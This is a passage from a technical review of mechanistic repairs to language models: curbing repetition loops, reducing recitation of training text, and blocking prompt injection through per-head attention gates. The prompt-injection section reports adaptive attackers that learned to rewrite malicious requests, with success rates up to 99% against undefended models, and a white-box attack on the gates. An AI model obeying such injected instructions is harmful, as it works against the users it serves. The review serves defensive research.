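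Their tests of the constant in the formula are also puzzling. A constant of 2 worked well, 1 was too weak, and 10 was so strong that it impaired in-context learning. But by step 512, all three values leave the heads at 16 percent of normal strength. The values differ mainly in the first few dozen tokens. At step 1, for example, the heads have 91 percent of their strength with a constant of 2 and 42 percent with 10. If the constant matters as much as they report, its effect must come mainly from the start of the reply, which doesn't fit their explanation that descaling counteracts a build-up during repetition.

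Descaling raised perplexity only slightly, from 2.21 to 2.25. However, this was measured on text the model wrote itself, and dull or repetitive text also has low perplexity. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that descaling could weaken in-context learning but give no figures. They tested descaling only on requested repetition and did not compare it with scaling down random heads.

The formula depends on the length of the reply, not on repetition. A reasoning model 10,000 tokens into a solution would have its induction heads reduced to 11 percent of normal strength even if it had never repeated itself, and it might still need those heads to copy an equation from the problem.

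### Silencing repetition neurons by layer

A typical model has hundreds of times more neurons than heads, so editing neurons might allow finer control. Doan and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by silencing 250 repetition neurons at a time in the first, middle or last fifth of the layers.

Silencing either the middle or the late neurons reduced loops. Silencing the late ones also lowered the share of patterned sequences that the model recognised by roughly 40 percentage points or more, compared with 1.5 to 7 points for the middle ones. Silencing the early neurons had almost no effect on recognition.

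Translation into English gave a similar result. Doan and colleagues used BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation out of 100. Across three source languages, silencing the middle neurons lowered BLEU by at most 0.8 points, while silencing the late ones lowered it by 3.6 to 12 points. In sentiment classification with five examples, silencing the late neurons lowered the score by about 3 points, and silencing the middle ones did not lower it.

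They therefore recommend silencing the middle neurons. This looks like a better tradeoff than removing induction heads. They also claim that it reduces repetition in translation, but their figures don't support that. The share of distinct two-word sequences should rise if a text becomes less repetitive, but it fell slightly in all six comparisons. None of their tasks required the model to reproduce a long passage exactly, so any harm to its ability to quote is unknown.

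Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, permanently edited the weights of four models in Google's Gemma 4 family. These models often loop when listing many facts. When asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model got most of the first 47 right and then gave "Volans" for every remaining entry.

To choose neurons, Lazaridis and colleagues estimated how much each one raised the probability of the loop's next token. They then tested edits on complete outputs and kept those that worked best. These edits deleted a neuron's output, amplified it or reversed its sign, depending on the model. The 26B model divides much of its MLP computation among separate blocks called experts and uses only a few for each token, so the researchers switched off experts instead. The table gives the number of loops in 96 new outputs from each model.

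| Model | Edit | Loops before | Loops after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2 neurons | 6 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3 neurons | 18 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 3 experts | 9 | 6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13 | 3 |

The new outputs were not very different from the old ones. Before the edits, the models looped only on four prompts that reworded those used to choose the edits, and not on two unrelated prompts. As a control, the chosen edits were compared with random edits of the same size and type. They beat every random edit in E4B but did no better than random edits in the 26B model.

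Reversing a single neuron in E2B eliminated all 13 loops in the outputs used to select it, but in the 96 new outputs it resolved five loops and caused three others. Even the better two-neuron edit reduced the share of list items that E2B got right from 79.5 to 69.5 percent and made E2B run to the length limit more often.

These neurons also probably don't belong to a fixed copying circuit. When Lazaridis and colleagues ranked E4B's neurons separately for different loops on the same prompt, the top 100 had only about 10 percent in common on average. With longer output limits, the two larger models often stopped repeating an entry verbatim but generated thousands of tokens correcting themselves about a fact they couldn't recall. In these cases, the edit removed the repetition but not the impasse that Duan and colleagues associate with loops.

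### Removing the text that the heads would copy

*LoopGuard* changes which earlier tokens the model's attention heads can access, without changing the heads or the weights. During generation, a model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The method checks the last 256 tokens for three warning signs: few distinct tokens, text that compresses unusually well, and a run of very confident predictions. If at least two appear and the repetition persists, it deletes the repeated stretch from the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, a thin sample of the older text, and some of the recent text outside the loop.

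The guard was tested under greedy decoding on prompts designed to cause loops. In a task that required structured data, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-1B looped every time without the guard, and in 1.3 and 1.7 percent of cases with it, respectively. In a second task, the guard reduced their loop rates from 93.5 and 94.7 percent to 2.7 and 2.3 percent.

This is also evidence for copying feedback, which predicts that removing the earlier copies should end a loop. A smaller cache alone does not explain the improvement, since pruning the cache continuously still left 79.8 percent of outputs looping. However, the experiment doesn't identify which heads had been attending to the deleted text, and the guard also removes some other context.

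The loop rates may make the method look better than it is, because an output counted as a loop only if it ran to at least 2,480 of the 2,500 tokens allowed. A model that repeated itself for 1,000 tokens and then stopped would not have been counted. The researchers also didn't report whether the extracted data was correct. On separate questions about long documents, the guard slightly improved the score, from 50.5 to 53.6. But it never intervenes in the first 64 tokens of a reply, and answers to such questions are usually short, so this test may be a poor measure of how much intervening harms answers.

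### Pruning heads to reduce recitation

*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* tries to stop models from reciting training text by switching off heads that they can do without. The researchers give each head a gate, which is either open or closed, and freeze all the model's weights. A trainable number α controls the gate. It starts at 5, and the gate closes when α reaches zero. Training minimises

max(0, L_gated − L_original) + 0.0001 × Σ σ(α)

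*L* is the prediction error on a sample of text, and σ converts α into a number between 0 and 1. The first term penalises pruning only if it makes predictions worse, while the second constantly pushes every gate to close. Because each gate jumps between open and closed, training uses the smooth function σ to calculate which way to adjust α. After 1,000 steps, the researchers keep the set of gates that gave the best predictions relative to the original model.

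Training the gates on Wikipedia text removed 729 of the 1,200 attention heads in GPT-2-XL. The model had originally continued 5,590 sequences exactly for 16 tokens, and it now recited 315 of them. Its perplexity on other Wikipedia text from the same benchmark improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Removing the same number of random heads raised perplexity to 146.82.

The random control suggests that the method did not find the heads responsible for memorisation. With random heads removed, GPT-2-XL recited only 140 of the 16-token sequences, fewer than when the method chose the heads. In the two Pythia models, random pruning reduced the recitation of 50-token sequences about as much as the method's pruning did. The gates were good at preserving fluency, but recitation fell whether or not they chose the heads, perhaps because exact recall is fragile and losing hundreds of heads disturbs it.

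The control for GPT-2-XL also has a problem. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the gates on a different benchmark and kept 642 heads instead of 471. The random-pruning counts are the same in both experiments, at 140, 330 and 910 for sequences of 16, 32 and 50 tokens. Averages over five random selections are unlikely to match at all three lengths when the numbers of heads differ so much, so at least one set of counts is probably a mistake.

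Perplexity may have improved because the pruned model specialised in Wikipedia prose, since the researchers trained the gates on one part of the Wikipedia benchmark and tested them on another. They report each pruned model's performance only on the benchmark that guided its pruning, so this model's ability to write code, recall facts or use a long prompt is unknown.

The gates select heads because they are redundant for predicting ordinary text, not because they copy, and the researchers didn't measure the heads' prefix-matching scores. They found that heads more often put nearly all their attention on one position when the model processed memorised text, and that pruning reduced this difference. In GPT-2-XL, the average gap between the top two tokens fell after pruning from 7.68 to 3.86 logits on memorised text, but only from 2.02 to 1.76 on other text. The researchers call this evidence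 correlational.

Some of the memorised text may also be easy to recover. The pruned GPT-2-XL still reproduced 23 percent of its 50-token sequences, which came with longer openings, compared with 6 percent of the 16-token ones. Huang and colleagues found that changing the prompt could bring back passages after edits meant to erase them. Pruning heads leaves the MLP weights untouched, so a changed prompt might bring back passages here too.

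### Holding a sink neuron in place

The patch that Yona and colleagues designed has the opposite aim from the repairs for loops, because it helps a model to keep copying. It prevents the false sinks that form in a long run of one word, in three steps:

1. While the model reads the prompt, the patch records the sink neuron's activity at the second token, where it should be low.
2. It gives the neuron that same activity at every later position in the prompt, but leaves the first token alone.
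3. It keeps the neuron at that level for every token the model generates.

The real sink survives, and no later token can become a false one. In LLaMA-2, the patch changes a single neuron.

The side effects were small but not always negligible. On five standard benchmarks, LLaMA-2's scores changed by −0.2 to +1.0 percentage points. Mistral's fell on all five, by 0.5 to 1.1 points, and LLaMA-1's score on a test of truthfulness fell by 1.8 points.

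The evidence that the patch works is much weaker than the evidence that it does little harm. Yona and colleagues show a few examples in which it stopped the divergence, but give no success rate. The patch should also block false sinks that form without exact repeats, since it acts on the neuron and not on the wording, but they did not measure how often it does. They also did not test whether it reduces how much training text a model releases, which was the original concern.

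### Gates against injected instructions

*Heads of Security* also uses a gate for each head, but these gates control how strongly the head attends to different kinds of token. The software that runs the model marks each token as trusted (such as the user's request), untrusted (such as a web page) or part of the chat format. Each head learns a setting *g* for each kind. The method adds log σ(*g*) to the attention score, which multiplies the token's weight by σ(*g*) before the weights are rescaled to add up to 100 percent. If a head divides its attention equally between a user's request and a planted instruction, a gate of σ(*g*) = 0.1 on untrusted text cuts the planted instruction's share from 50 to 9 percent.

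Llama-3.3-70B needs only 46,080 of these settings. The researchers trained them on pairs of answers, one following the user's instructions and the other following an injected instruction, and left the model's weights unchanged.

They tested the gates against attackers that adapt to the defence. In the first test, a language model learned by trial and error to rewrite malicious requests so that the target would act on them. The table gives the success rate of the best attacker against each version of two models. SecAlign is a rival defence that fine-tunes the model.

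| Model | No defence | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

The undefended GPT-OSS-20B resisted every fixed attack in the same benchmark, so results from fixed attacks would have been misleading. Even the success rates for adaptive attacks may be too low. The attacker trained against the gated GPT-OSS model succeeded only 3 percent of the time, less often than one trained against SecAlign. The researchers think it had too few early successes to learn from, so a better-trained attacker might succeed more often.

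In the second test, the attacker had access to the model's internals and used an attack developed specifically against the gates. The attack still succeeded in half the cases, but it needed about three times as much computation as it did against the undefended model.

The gated models scored close to the originals on standard question-answering tests. These tests contained only trusted text, which gives the gates little to act on, so the results from agent tasks are more informative. On one agent benchmark, the rate at which Llama followed injected instructions fell from 23.1 to 0.9 percent, and the model completed slightly more tasks than before. On another, AgentDyn, the rate fell from 18.5 to 1.4 percent, but task completion without attacks also fell, from 33.7 to 18.3 percent.

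The gates also made GPT-OSS-20B worse at reporting attacks. When asked to summarise emails and report any planted instructions, the undefended model flagged 11 percent of them and the gated model 3 percent. A minority of heads had learned to attend more to untrusted text, and with only those heads' gates active, the model flagged 28 percent. Some heads apparently help the model detect attacks, and the full set of gates weakens that ability.

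The gates may affect copying heads, but they could work even if copying doesn't cause injection. The researchers did not identify which of the gated heads were induction heads. They found that, with the gates on, injected text looked less like user text in the model's internal activity, which fits Ye and colleagues' explanation that models confuse roles.

Gating each head separately worked better than gating all heads equally. When attention to untrusted text was cut to about a tenth in every head of GPT-OSS-20B, attacks on the first benchmark succeeded 1.5 percent of the time and the model completed 50.8 percent of its tasks under attack. With the learned gates, attacks succeeded 1.1 percent of the time and the model completed 59.6 percent of its tasks. A model has to read a web page to use it, and some heads evidently need fuller access than others.

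### When the user wants a copy

The repairs are hard to rank because they address different failures and the researchers measured different costs.

| Repair | What it changes | Models tested | Main gain | Measured cost | Untested risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descaling | Top 2% of heads on a copying task | 7B | Ends runaway repetition, but after about 119 of 512 requested copies | Perplexity up from 2.21 to 2.25 | Errors when copying late in a long reply |
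| Silencing middle repetition neurons | 250 neurons | 8B | Fewer loops | Up to 7 points on pattern tasks and 0.8 BLEU | Errors in quotations and code |
| Gemma 4 weight edits | 2 to 1,062 neurons, or 3 experts | E2B to 31B | Loops down from 46 to 12 in 384 outputs | Less complete lists in the smallest model | Little effect on unrelated prompts |
| Clearing repeated text from the cache | Stored context | 1B and 1.7B | Loops down from at least 93.5% to at most 2.7% | None found in question answering | Damage to text that has to repeat |
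| Pruning redundant heads | 24 to 61% of heads | 1.5B to 6.9B | In GPT-2-XL, recited 16-token sequences down from 5,590 to 315 | Almost none on the benchmark used for tuning | Loss of other abilities, and recall with different prompts |
| Sink-neuron patch | One neuron in LLaMA-2 | 7B | Stops divergence in a few examples | Up to 1.8 points on benchmarks | No reduction in released training text |
| Attention gates | Where each head reads | 20B and 70B | Best adaptive attacker down from at least 97% to at most 10% | Fewer completed tasks on AgentDyn, fewer attacks flagged | Better-trained attackers, and errors when quoting untrusted text |

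Every repair that weakens copying to break loops also risks introducing errors into text the model should copy exactly. Suppose a model copies each token with a probability of 99.9 percent. It will reproduce a 40-token web address correctly 96 percent of the time, and a loop will have the same chance of surviving its next 40 tokens. If a repair lowers the per-token probability to 98 percent, the loop has a 55 percent chance of breaking within 40 tokens, and the web address has the same chance of containing an error.

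Quotations, code and retrieval all depend on exact copying. A program has to reuse a variable name exactly, and an assistant that looks up an order number has to report every digit. Repairs at the output can also interfere with this copying. When Lazaridis and colleagues set a repetition penalty of 1.3 on Gemma 4 E4B, 22 of 30 attempts at one program ran to the length limit with increasingly broken syntax. The errors included an invented command that resembled one the model had already used.

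An induction head does the same thing in an unwanted loop as in repetition the user requested, so its activity can't easily be used to distinguish them. The difference lies in what the user asked for and whether the task is finished. Other parts of the model may represent this, but the Qwen Team found that the internal features active in unwanted loops also become active when a user asks for repetition.

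A repair can do less harm if it acts only when something outside the head indicates that copying is unwanted. The attention gates have such a signal because the software marks which text is untrusted. *LoopGuard* has to infer from the output that the model is in a loop. This is safer than weakening the heads all the time, but the inference can be wrong. If the correct answer ends in 700 zeros, as in Duan and colleagues' square-root problem, the text has few distinct tokens, compresses well and is easy to predict. The guard would probably treat it as a loop and delete the zeros from the cache, which could leave the model without an accurate count of how many it had written.
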